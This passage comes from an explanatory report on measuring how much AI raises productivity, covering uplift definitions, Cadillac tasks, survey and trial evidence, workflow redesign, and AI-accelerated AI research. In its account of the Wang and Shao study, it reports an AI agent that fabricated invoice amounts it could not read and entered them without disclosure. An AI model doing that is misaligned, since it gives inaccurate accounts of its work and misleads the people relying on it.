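The proof also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. But if the engineer's company can use only so many documents and pull requests, its profit might grow with the square root of the earlier measure of value. Profit would then rise by a factor of √1.41 ≈ 1.19, or 19%, below the supposed minimum of 33%. Cunningham and Whitfill's second definition of value uplift avoids this problem. It compares the hours the engineer would need without AI to produce work as valuable as the new day's with the hours it takes with AI. The engineer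 would still need 41% more hours without AI, because the engineer ranks the possible mixes of work in the same order as before. An evaluator should therefore say whether a "40% gain" means 40% more profit or the equivalent of 40% more hours.

### Larger speed-ups and wider ranges

A range of 33% to 50% is narrow enough for most decisions. In METR's harder example, a pull request takes five hours before AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. The engineer again splits the day equally between the two and goes from 0.8 pull requests a day to four.

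| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

An employer who knew only that the gain was somewhere between 67% and 200% would have trouble deciding how many engineers to hire.

Statistical offices narrow such ranges by updating the basket of goods often and multiplying the changes together, which gives a chained index. An extension of METR's first example shows how this works for tasks. If the time for a pull request falls in two equal proportional steps, from 60 minutes to about 42 and then to 30, the engineer does 5.7 pull requests a day after the first step and eight after the second. In each step, uplift on old tasks is 8 / (4 + 4 × 0.707) = 1.17 and uplift on new tasks is (4 + 5.66) / 8 = 1.21. Multiplying the two steps gives 1.17² ≈ 1.37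 and 1.21² ≈ 1.46, so the range shrinks from 33–50% to about 37–46%, and more steps narrow it further.

| Number of steps | Range when pull requests become twice as fast | Range when they become five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33–50% | 67–200% |
| 2 | 37–46% | 91–162% |
| 4 | 39–44% | 106–142% |

To do this, a company has to record, at several points while the AI is improving, what its staff do and how long each task takes. If it has only one record from before AI and another from three years later, it can calculate only the one-step range, and it can't go back to collect the records in between.

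Chaining can also mislead if speeds go up and down. Suppose staff get a tool that halves the time for pull requests, then lose access to it and return to their old mix. Nothing has changed overall, but the chained bounds are −11% and +13%. Averaging the bounds is also unreliable. The geometric mean of the two one-step bounds equals the gain in value in both of METR's examples only because the engineer splits the day equally. If the faster tasks took 10% of the day and became five times faster, the bounds would be 9% and 40% and their geometric mean 23%, while the gain in value for someone who kept the same split of time would be 17.5%.

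If there is no record from the intermediate steps, an evaluator can estimate how readily people switch between tasks. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, sets out the calculation. If AI makes a share s of someone's time β times as productive, output is multiplied by

((1 − s) + sβ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)).

Here σ again measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and when σ is 1 the formula becomes β^s. The table gives the gain when tasks that take 10% of a person's time become five times faster. The gain depends heavily on whether the 10% is measured in a week before AI or a week after.

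| σ | Gain if 10% is the share before AI | Gain if 10% is the share after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mix never changes) | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26% |
| 1 (time shares never change) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |
| Perfect substitutes | 400% | Impossible, because all the time would go to the faster tasks |

An evaluator who knows the faster tasks' share of time before and after AI can work out σ, because the ratio of time on those tasks to time on everything else changes by a factor of β^(σ−1). Suppose β is 5 and the faster tasks took 10% of the week before AI and take 36% now. The ratio has risen fivefold, from 1:9 to 5:9, so σ is 2 and the gain is 40%. If the share had stayed at 10%, σ would be 1 and the gain 17.5%. Kwa (2026) uses economic models to make a similar conversion for Anthropic's researchers, starting from an eightfold rise in merged code.

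### Tasks people do only because AI made them cheap

A single value of σ may not describe very large changes. Cunningham compares them to an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Most people spend almost nothing on gold, so judged by what they bought before, the invention hardly matters. Suppose they then start spending 1% of their income on things made of gold. At the old price, that gold would have cost their whole income, so judged by what they buy now, they seem twice as rich. This clearly overstates their gain, because a gold doorknob is only slightly better than a brass one.

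AI has a similar effect on tasks. Cunningham also compares this effect to a Cadillac suddenly costing the same as a Toyota, and METR now uses the name "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick and that adds much less value than one would estimate from the time saved. In an invented example, a researcher works 160 hours a month and makes no interactive dashboards, because each would take 20 hours. With AI, a dashboard takes one hour, and the researcher makes six. Two of them are each worth three hours of the researcher's other work, and the other four are each worth an hour and a half.

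The six dashboards would have taken 120 hours by hand and took six, which looks like a saving of 114 hours. But they are worth 2 × 3 + 4 × 1.5 = 12 hours of other work, so the gain is six hours. For the whole month, the measures are:

- uplift on old tasks: 160/160, or no gain;
- uplift in value: (154 + 12) / 160, or +4%;
- uplift on new tasks: (154 + 120) / 160, or +71%.

If a dashboard had taken 200 hours by hand instead of 20, uplift on new tasks would be (154 + 1,200) / 160 = 8.5, but the gain in value would still be 4%. Uplift on new tasks can therefore overstate value without limit, because AI appears to save more time on a task the less practical that task was before AI.

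Cunningham gives an example from his own work. Suppose he spends five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. He then seems to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But his choices show only that a review is worth at least five minutes of his time and less than eight hours, since he didn't do such reviews before. *Formal Uplift* reports that one of its two authors began to build personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app at the first attempt. Work that would have taken months now takes minutes, but the paper calls the change in value modest because he had done almost no such work before.

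This inference works when people avoided a task because it took too many hours. It is weaker when the obstacle was a deadline or a missing skill. If a company wanted an analysis by the next morning and it took a week by hand, nobody would have attempted it, even if it was worth at least a week's work. METR's survey report also notes that speed measures can miss high-value tasks that AI makes possible.

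There is little evidence on how common Cadillac tasks are. In METR's study of its staff's Claude Code transcripts, one person looked back at eight pull requests and judged that they wouldn't have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand. An internal Anthropic survey cited by METR puts such work at 27% of what staff do with Claude. Even these shares could greatly change the estimated uplift. If 20 hours with AI produced work that would have taken 100 hours by hand, the apparent uplift is 5. If 47 of those 100 hours were for tasks worth nothing, it drops to 53/20 = 2.65. The tasks are presumably worth something, so the uplift in value lies between these figures.

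Epoch AI took the new-task approach to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged pull request by hand. For 41 core contributors, 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The rise could therefore come from faster work on the same kinds of change, or from more changes that nobody would have bothered to make in 2025. The estimates are also rough, since the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest for a typical pull request.

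Evaluators can find Cadillac tasks by asking people to list everything they did last week and mark what they would have done without AI. Cunningham also suggests adding an artificial delay to each task, such as five minutes of CAPTCHA puzzles, and seeing which tasks people drop. If the researcher had to wait an extra hour for each dashboard, four of the six would no longer be worth making. An evaluator would learn, without asking, that those four are worth between one and two hours each. Few employers would agree to an hour's delay, but even a delay of a few minutes would identify the tasks that people barely care about.

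### Tamkin and McCrory's estimate for the US economy

In 2025 Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory tried to turn time saved in chats into a productivity gain for the United States. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* describes the steps:

1. They took 100,000 conversations with Claude and had Claude estimate how long a professional would need for the same work without AI, and how long the user had spent. The work would have taken about 90 minutes on average, and AI cut the time by about 80%.
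2. They matched each conversation to an O\*NET task and took the median times for each task.
3. They had Claude estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time between O\*NET tasks, and weighted occupations by their share of all US wages. Tasks that didn't appear in the conversations counted as no faster.
4. They added up the gains with Hulten's theorem and assumed that AI would take ten years to reach the whole economy.

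The result was an extra 1.8% of labour productivity growth a year, about as much as the country's total growth since 2019. Anthropic presents this as an exercise based on current models and usage, not a prediction.

Hulten's theorem concerns small improvements. If an activity that accounts for a tenth of all costs becomes 1% more productive, total output rises by about 0.1%. For larger improvements, economists often multiply the share by the logarithm of the speed-up, which amounts to assuming that people keep spending the same share of their time on the activity (σ = 1). METR reconstructs Tamkin and McCrory's calculation in this form. Claude is in regular use for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and an 80% cut in time is a fivefold speed-up, so the gain is

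0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.18,

which METR gives as about 17%. Spread over ten years, that is roughly 1.8% a year.

The result also depends on the choice of measure. If the mix of tasks never changed, the same inputs would give a gain of 10%, since 1 / (0.89 + 0.11/5) = 1.10. If the 11% were instead a share of people's time after they had AI, the uplift on new tasks would be 44%, since 0.89 + 0.11 × 5 = 1.44.

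The weights behind the 17% estimate come from O\*NET, which mostly describes work before AI. These weights make the estimate too low only if people now spend a larger share of their time on tasks that AI speeds up. If someone keeps spending four hours a week on a task that has become five times faster, they do five times as much of it, and Hulten's theorem already allows for that increase.

METR nevertheless thinks the estimate is probably too high, because each O\*NET task covers many smaller ones. One of its examples is preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". Suppose an office worker used to spend ten hours a week on this task, all of it writing delicate letters that AI doesn't help with. The worker now spends eight hours on letters and two on summarizing long reports, which would have taken ten hours by hand. The conversations show a fivefold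 speed-up for this O\*NET task, and its share of the week hasn't changed, so applying Hulten's theorem counts all ten hours as five times more productive. But the letters take as long as ever, and the gain, which could be close to zero, is only the value of the summaries minus the value of two more hours of letters.

Tamkin and McCrory's most extreme example could be a case of this. People took 11 minutes to complete curriculum development tasks that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours by hand. Some teachers would have spent the 4.5 hours, but others would have reused last year's plan.

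Other weaknesses in the estimate mostly push it up as well. Anthropic acknowledges that people probably bring Claude the cases where they expect it to help most, and that the conversations leave out the time people spend checking and correcting the work. The earlier randomised trials it lists mostly found smaller time savings, from 14% to 56%, and sometimes a loss of time. The time estimates are also only moderately accurate. For 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times. Developers' own estimates reached 0.50, though they knew the code and Claude saw only a title and description.

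In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with a million Claude conversations and a million records from business customers who use Claude through their own software. They also varied the assumptions.

| Assumption | Extra productivity growth, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Same method as Tamkin and McCrory | 1.8 |
| Gains reduced by the share of tasks at which Claude fails | 1.0–1.2 |
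| Tasks within a job are complements (σ = 0.5) | 0.7–0.9 |
| Complements, and gains reduced for failures | 0.6–0.8 |
| Tasks within a job are substitutes (σ = 1.5) | 2.2–2.6 |
| Same method, counting every task with at least 15 conversations | About 5 |

The 1.8 in the first row isn't independent support for the original figure. With ten times as many conversations, many more rare tasks appear, so the researchers had to decide how common a task must be before it counts. They chose a threshold of 0.02% because it reproduced the earlier result. Without that threshold the estimate nearly triples, a bigger change than any other assumption in the table makes. Appel and colleagues also apply one speed-up to each O\*NET task, so their range for σ covers switching between O\*NET tasks but not within them. Measuring switching within tasks would require knowing which letters, memos and summaries people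 wrote before they had AI, and O\*NET doesn't record this.

### What workers say about speed and value

Another way to estimate value is to ask people. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical work. Academics and PhD students were the largest group, with 129 people, followed by software engineers (87), researchers (71) and founders or managers (48). One question was about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Three were about value:

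- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
- how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them;
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

The question about months is close to Cunningham and Whitfill's time-based definition of uplift in value. The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for the three value questions. When one of the value questions was asked for different dates, the median respondent put the uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

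The theory predicts this order if people answer the speed question with their new tasks in mind. Someone who spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand has an uplift on new tasks of 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if AI helps with nothing else. A small website may add little value, however. METR expected to find many such cases and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. The gap may be small because some people thought about speed when answering the questions about value, which would make the value figures too high. Others may have answered the speed question about their old tasks, which would make the speed figure too low for the new ones.

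METR has several reasons to doubt the size of the answers. Developers in its early-2025 trial overestimated how much time AI saved them, and questions about value are harder to answer than questions about time. The answers to the question about fractions should have matched those to the question about months, but they differed noticeably. METR's staff, who know about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may be better calibrated or have overcorrected.

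METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported a tenfold or greater gain in value on at least two questions. It could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample is also unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded and many other respondents came from its staff's networks. The survey is therefore better evidence that speed and value differ than that AI has doubled the value of technical work. METR recommends that AI companies running such surveys ask about value, and that they survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

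How much value an evaluator finds also depends on whose value they count. In a representative survey of South Korean workers, Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, found that 51.8% used generative AI for work and that it cut working time by 3.8%. But workers who saved more time didn't report noticeably more output, and mostly took the time as leisure during working hours. The theory can include this because Cunningham and Whitfill let people choose leisure. If a worker finishes a report an hour early and relaxes, the worker gains an hour, but the employer gets the same report as before and gains nothing. An evaluator measuring the employer's gain therefore needs to ask what workers did with the time they saved.

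## Evaluating a redesigned workflow instead of a single task

An hour saved on one step is often worth little to an employer until the steps around it change too. Redesigning a workflow means changing who does which steps, in what order and to what standard, instead of adding AI to one existing step.

### Electric motors and delayed gains

The best-known precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts, and they gained little. According to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, David argued that visible gains had to wait until businesses redesigned their workflows and buildings.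 Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft.

An evaluator in 1900 who tested an electric motor on a factory's old shafts could have measured its value there correctly and still badly underestimated what motors would do for manufacturing. Large gains can come decades after a technology is introduced, but we can't conclude from this case that AI will follow the same path, because technologies that never become important also start with small gains.

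Firms have to invest in things like training and new processes to benefit from a technology that many industries can use. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) points out that national accounts record these investments poorly. Suppose a firm has 100 people who each produce one unit a day, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work. Measured output falls from 100 to 90 units a day. If the redesign is worth as much as the units those ten would have made, true output is still 100. The next year, all 100 people return to production and make 1.2 units each a day. Measured output rises by a third, from 90 to 120, but true output rises by only 20%, from 100 to 120. Statistics therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later, which gives the curve its J shape.

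Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the hidden investments in computer hardware and software would raise the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. The earlier working paper by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) also looked at AI and found "small but growing" effects, but that was years before chatbots reached most offices.

### Whether firms that use AI follow this pattern

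The most detailed data on chatbots come from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records, then compared how earnings and hours had changed since the release of ChatGPT for chatbot users and similar non-users. The average effects were close to zero, and the data rule out anything larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire or lay off people at a different rate from the others.

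Work inside these firms had changed much more than earnings or hours had. About 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use, and 39% of those provided training. About 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots where the employer had encouraged use, bought a chatbot or trained people, compared with 8% where the employer did nothing. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

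Humlum and Vestergaard think some organisations may be at the bottom of a J-curve, though they note that many workers already report large time savings. The data are compatible with a J-curve but don't test for one. Earnings and hours would also have stayed flat if chatbots had done little for firms' output, and the researchers had firms' financial results only up to 2022. The same doubt applies to the firms Chen and Stratton studied, which wrote more code after adopting agents but didn't clearly resolve more issues.

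The kind of new work people do may help show whether the extra work is temporary or lasting. In the Danish survey, about 26% of the new AI-related tasks were integration, such as writing a policy on AI use or fitting a coding assistant to a project. Most of that work should shrink once the new workflow is running. Another 35% were quality review, ethics and compliance, which may last for as long as the AI makes mistakes. An evaluator who records both as "time spent on AI" can't tell whether a disappointing first year is due to temporary setup work or is typical of the years to come.

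### When checking grows

Suppose a report takes eight hours, six for drafting and two for checking, and AI cuts the drafting to one hour. An evaluator with a fixed task list still counts two hours for checking and predicts a total of three. But AI drafts can contain plausible mistakes, and the person checking may not know where the figures came from. If checking rises to four hours, the total is five, and the uplift is 8/5 = 1.6 instead of 8/3 ≈ 2.7.

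Who does the checking also matters. Suppose a junior analyst who costs $40 an hour writes the drafts, and a senior colleague who costs $100 an hour has 40 hours a week to check them.

| | Before AI | AI in the old workflow | Redesigned workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, by the junior | 6 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| First check, by the junior | none | none | 2 hours |
| Final check, by the senior | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
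| Total time per report | 8 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Cost per report | $440 | $440 | $320 |
| Most reports the senior can check in a week | 20 | 10 | 20 |

With AI in the old workflow, each report takes three hours less but costs the same as before, because the firm has replaced junior hours with more expensive senior hours. The senior's limited time also means the team can produce only half as many reports. In the redesigned workflow, the junior traces every figure to its source before the senior sees the draft. Each report still takes five hours in total, so an evaluator who only added up hours would conclude that the redesign had achieved nothing.

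The redesign works only if the junior catches the mistakes that the senior would have caught in those two hours. Timesheets don't record this, so the evaluator also has to count the errors that reach the client.

### Handing over a step or the whole task

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) examines how work changes when AI does part of it. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. For each task, they hired three freelance professionals and ran four AI agents, making 48 human recordings and 64 agent recordings. Software then divided the recorded clicks, keystrokes and screenshots into steps so that the researchers could match one worker's steps with another's.

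People and agents shared 83% of their steps and nearly always did them in the same order, but they carried them out differently. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, including visual design, while people mostly used ordinary software and could see the result as they worked. Someone comparing only the lists of steps would miss this difference and think the two were close to interchangeable. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so.

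When agents and people both finished a task correctly, the agents took 88% less time. The two versions of one agent cost $0.94 and $2.39 per task, compared with $24.79 for a person. These costs don't include the time someone would spend checking for made-up amounts, and the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than people's. The agents ran on 2025 models, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. But leaving out the cost of checking is a problem in any such comparison, whatever the model.

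About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI, because the freelancers could use any tools they liked. Those who used AI for a single step, such as finding ideas for a logo, worked 24.3% faster than people without AI. Their steps matched those of people without AI 76.8% of the time, close to the 84.0% match within that group. A task list from before AI would still describe their work fairly well, so an evaluator could keep using it.

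Freelancers who relied on AI for the whole task were 17.7% slower than people without it, and their match was only 40.3%. They spent much of their time reviewing and debugging what the AI had produced. But only a quarter of the 48 workflows used AI, and three quarters of those 12 used it for single steps, so the slowdown is based on about three workflows. Wang and colleagues also suspect that people who hand over the whole task tend to know less about it. The result illustrates how checking can use up the time saved, but it is far too weak to estimate the effect in other workplaces.

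Which part of a task people give an agent can matter more than how much of it they give. On one data analysis task, an agent got stuck looking for the files, and a benchmark would have recorded only that it failed. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial of a reorganised process took place in Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports its final results. About 106,000 women were randomly assigned to have their scans read in one of two ways. In the usual process, two radiologists read every scan. In the new one, an AI system rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the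 highest risk.

The new process detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual one, without more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had already shown that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

Most of that 44% must come from the change in how many radiologists read each scan. Reading 100 scans twice takes 200 readings. Cutting that by 44% leaves 112, enough to read every scan once and about a dozen of them twice. If the clinics had shown the AI's marks to both radiologists and changed nothing else, they would still have needed all 200 readings.

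Testing the AI alone, on stored scans with known outcomes, would have been much cheaper. It could have shown how well the system ranks scans by risk, but not whether one radiologist who sees the AI's marks misses more cancers than two who don't. The trial tested this for the process as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks, and a clinic that adopts only one of them shouldn't expect the same results. The number of readings also doesn't measure the time spent on them, since a radiologist may spend longer on a scan when nobody else will look at it.

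### Experiments in offices

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble that tested AI under two ways of organising the same work. In the experiment, 791 professionals spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with one person from research and one from the commercial side. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs had an AI tool based on GPT-4. Experts then scored the quality of the ideas without knowing which group each came from.

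The table shows the improvement over people working alone without AI, in standard deviations (how much scores typically vary from person to person).

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 (baseline) | 0.37 |
| In a pair | 0.24 | 0.39 |

AI added 0.37 for people working alone but only 0.15 for pairs, and the gain for pairs was not statistically significant. If the benefits of AI and teamwork had simply added together, pairs with AI would have reached about 0.61. Much of the benefit of AI therefore seems to overlap with the benefit of working with a colleague. Without AI, researchers suggested more technical ideas and commercial staff more commercial ones, but with AI both groups made more balanced proposals.

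In the experiment, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. This supports replacing pairs with individuals who have AI for a single day of work on early product ideas, but it doesn't show what would happen after a year in which researchers and commercial staff no longer learn from each other. People with AI also had an hour's training in how to use it, so the gain is the combined effect of the tool and the training.

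*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a much longer experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. The researchers randomly gave half of the workers Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into email, documents and video meetings, and used the software's records to follow the workers for six months. Workers had spent 11.7 hours a week on email. A licence cut this by 1.3 hours on average, and by an estimated 3.6 hours for people whom the licence led to use Copilot in at least half of the weeks. An employer that buys a licence for everybody should expect a saving closer to 1.3 hours, because many people will rarely use it.

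Time in meetings didn't change, even though people used Copilot most in meetings. Dillon and colleagues think the main reason is that workers can change how they handle email on their own, but need their colleagues to agree to shorter meetings. For the typical worker, only about 12% of close colleagues had Copilot. The half of the sample with more such colleagues didn't change their meetings noticeably more, but even in that group, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average.

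Meetings could also have improved without any change in total meeting time. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, points out that if AI makes meetings more useful, people may move more work into them, such as brainstorming. The main study found no shift in the types of meeting that would support this explanation, though it didn't record what people said in them.

This experiment tested access to Copilot for scattered individuals, though it is sometimes cited as a test of whether AI changes how companies work. Giving individuals access in this way resembles installing an electric motor in a factory but keeping the old drive shafts. Use also varied widely by firm, from an average of 6% of weeks at one to 75% at another, and a person's employer predicted their use better than their earlier work patterns did. Something about how firms introduced Copilot probably mattered,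 but the researchers couldn't observe what it was.

### A simulated redesign of 10,000 public-sector jobs

People who favour redesign often expect it to move workers towards tasks that AI can't do. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* tested this expectation with a simulation. The researchers took 10,000 UK Civil Service roles with high average exposure but some low-exposure tasks. They asked a language model to remove the tasks AI could now do, replace each with a more productive one, and propose further work for any time left over. The model didn't see the exposure scores.

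Average exposure fell only from 0.456 to 0.447, partly because the model replaced just 12% of tasks. The removed tasks had an average exposure of 0.599 and their replacements 0.517, so the expected fall is roughly 0.12 × 0.082, or 0.01. Of the replacements, 66% explicitly involved reviewing or checking AI output. The share of working time spent on checking and other assurance work rose from 8.7% to 14.5%, or from about three hours to more than five in a 37-hour week.

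The model filled the spare time mostly with routine reports and monitoring, which had an exposure score of 0.55, compared with 0.41 for the tasks people kept. When the researchers told it to add only work that AI couldn't already do well, average exposure still fell only to 0.444, because the added work took up only about 3% of working time.

In a second exercise, the model had to remove one post from each of 80 teams and regroup the remaining work. The number of posts fell by 6.4%, but distinct roles fell by 17.7%, from 603 to 496, because the model merged overlapping roles. It never removed a senior post. An evaluator who scored the old roles one by one would have missed the mergers and the drop in junior jobs from which future senior staff could come.

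A simulation like this can apply the same instructions to thousands of jobs, which no group of managers could do. It shows that unguided redesign by a language model tends to produce more checking, and that changing the instructions alters the result only slightly. It also gives managers a first proposal to critique. An organisation that doesn't want its staff to spend their days approving AI output therefore has a reason to say so before the redesign starts.

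The simulation can't show what the Civil Service would actually do, because no managers or postholders reviewed the proposals. The hours are guesses based on the order of tasks in job advertisements, and each result comes from a single run. "Review the AI's output" may appear partly because language models tend to write that phrase. A different language model scored the new tasks, and the researchers accept that some of the fall in exposure may come from wording. The simulation also doesn't test whether the redesigned jobs would produce more or better work. A job can become far more productive while its exposure stays the same, so 0.447 is not evidence that redesign fails.

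### Setting up the comparison

An evaluation should compare whole pieces of work, from the request to a result that somebody accepts, and include everyone who works on them. In the Danish survey, 4% of people who had never used a chatbot still reported new work because of chatbots. Suppose ten people in an office use AI and save two hours a week each, while ten colleagues without it spend an extra hour each checking the results. Comparing users with non-users shows a difference of three hours per person, but the office saves only 10 hours across 20 people, or half an hour each. When work passes between people like this, it is better to compare whole offices or teams.

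A redesign can also help without any AI. Suppose a benefits office handles 20 cases a day in its old workflow and 30 after it introduces AI and a new workflow together. The new workflow may account for some of the ten extra cases. If the office would have handled 22 with AI in the old workflow and 24 with the new workflow alone, AI adds two cases a day to the old workflow and six to the new one. Finding this out takes four groups, as at Procter & Gamble, so that each workflow is tested with and without AI. Sometimes the new workflow can't be tested without AI. The Swedish clinics could hardly have done so, because their new process used AI to select which scans needed a second reader.

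The follow-up has to be long enough for the time saved to exceed the time spent setting up the new workflow. If a redesign takes 400 hours of meetings and training and then saves 20 hours a week, it breaks even after 20 weeks, and a 12-week trial would end with a net loss of 160 hours. Reporting the set-up hours separately from the weekly saving lets readers calculate both the break-even point and the net result of the trial. Some outcomes are also slow to appear. In the Swedish trial, the cancers that radiologists had missed were found only later, and nobody could have calculated the 80.5% without them. However, a longer follow-up means the AI system may be out of date by the time the results are ready, as Copilot's 2023 version now is. The new division of work may last longer than the system, so the results should describe it in full.

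Hours alone are a poor measure of outcomes, as the example of the junior and the senior shows. The evaluator also needs to measure cost, how many pieces of work are finished, how long clients wait and how many errors get through. Errors are the hardest to count, because the people who missed them can't report them. One solution is to plant a few known mistakes in drafts before checking starts, see how many the checkers find, and remove the rest before anything leaves the office.

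Evaluating a redesigned workflow depends on a record of who does what, made before the AI is introduced. A year later, few people will remember how long checking used to take. For a small team, a diary of one ordinary week is probably enough, with a line for each step giving the person, the time, what they handed on and to whom. Keeping the same diary after the redesign will show which steps disappeared, moved to someone else or were added. Screen recordings like those Wang and colleagues used are more detailed, but they don't capture conversations in the corridor, and many people will work differently when they know software is recording them.

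## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

Companies that build AI also use it to build the next version. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. How much this speeds up research matters for safety, because some AI companies tie precautions to it. A company that overestimates the speedup may take burdensome precautions before it needs them, while one that underestimates it may take them too late.

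### Anthropic's threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, models can reach the threshold for automated AI research in two ways:

- Substitution: the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
- Dramatic acceleration: Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate, and the automation of research could plausibly explain much of the doubling. The baseline is the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect or the fastest it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much, whichever is higher. Gains from more staff or more computing power don't count.

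Anthropic's precautions for this threshold include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, and risk reports reviewed by an outside expert. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry protect models against theft by states, but says it can't commit to this on its own.

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the doubling refers to progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, so a normal year brings a 3 × 3 = 9-fold improvement and a year at double the rate brings 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient instead of three. Doubling researchers' productivity could therefore still leave a company far from the threshold.

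### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa worked out what the eightfold figure would imply for research. The note gives Kwa's own view, and some colleagues disagree with it.

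In Kwa's simplest model, a researcher divides the day between coding and everything else, such as planning experiments and discussing results. If β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, and code output rises by a factor M, research output per person rises by a factor

U = M^β.

If coding takes half the time, U = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83. This uses the square-root formula from the example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests, and it assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of the work.

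Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people thought reasonable. The gain would be 1.9-fold if coding took 30% of the time and 4.3-fold if it took 70%.

How well code makes up for other work (σ) has surprisingly little effect, as Kwa's results show.

| σ | Share of time on coding now | Speed-up per hour of coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 23.3 | 2.75 |
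| 1 | 50% | 8.0 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.8 | 2.91 |

Anthropic reported that people produce eight times as much code, but not how much faster they write it. If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers cut their coding time to about a third of what it was, so they must write code 23 times as fast to produce that much. This leaves them a lot of time for other work. If extra code is a good substitute, they code for most of the day and need to write it only 4.8 times as fast. These differences nearly cancel out in the estimate of how much AI speeds up research overall.

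The eightfold rise also rules out the most pessimistic case, in which every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. In that case, even if researchers spent no time coding, they could at most double their other work, so code output could at most double too.

This stability is partly a coincidence, because the effects cancel best when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4. If code output had risen 30-fold, the same equations would give anything from 3.5 to 8.5 as σ goes from 0.5 to 2. Code output was still growing in mid-2026, so the result may soon depend more on σ.

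### What lowers the estimate

The simple model treats all code alike, but AI probably helps less with high-stakes code, where mistakes do more harm. Kwa tried a version in which half of coding time went to high-stakes code before AI. In this version, AI makes people about 23 times as fast on the low-stakes half and 2.8 times as fast on the high-stakes half, and research output rises 2.5-fold. Other plausible splits give 2.3 to 2.7.

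Three other problems could push the figure below 2. In the simple model, this would happen only if more than half of the eightfold rise were worthless, since a fourfold rise gives 4^0.5 = 2.

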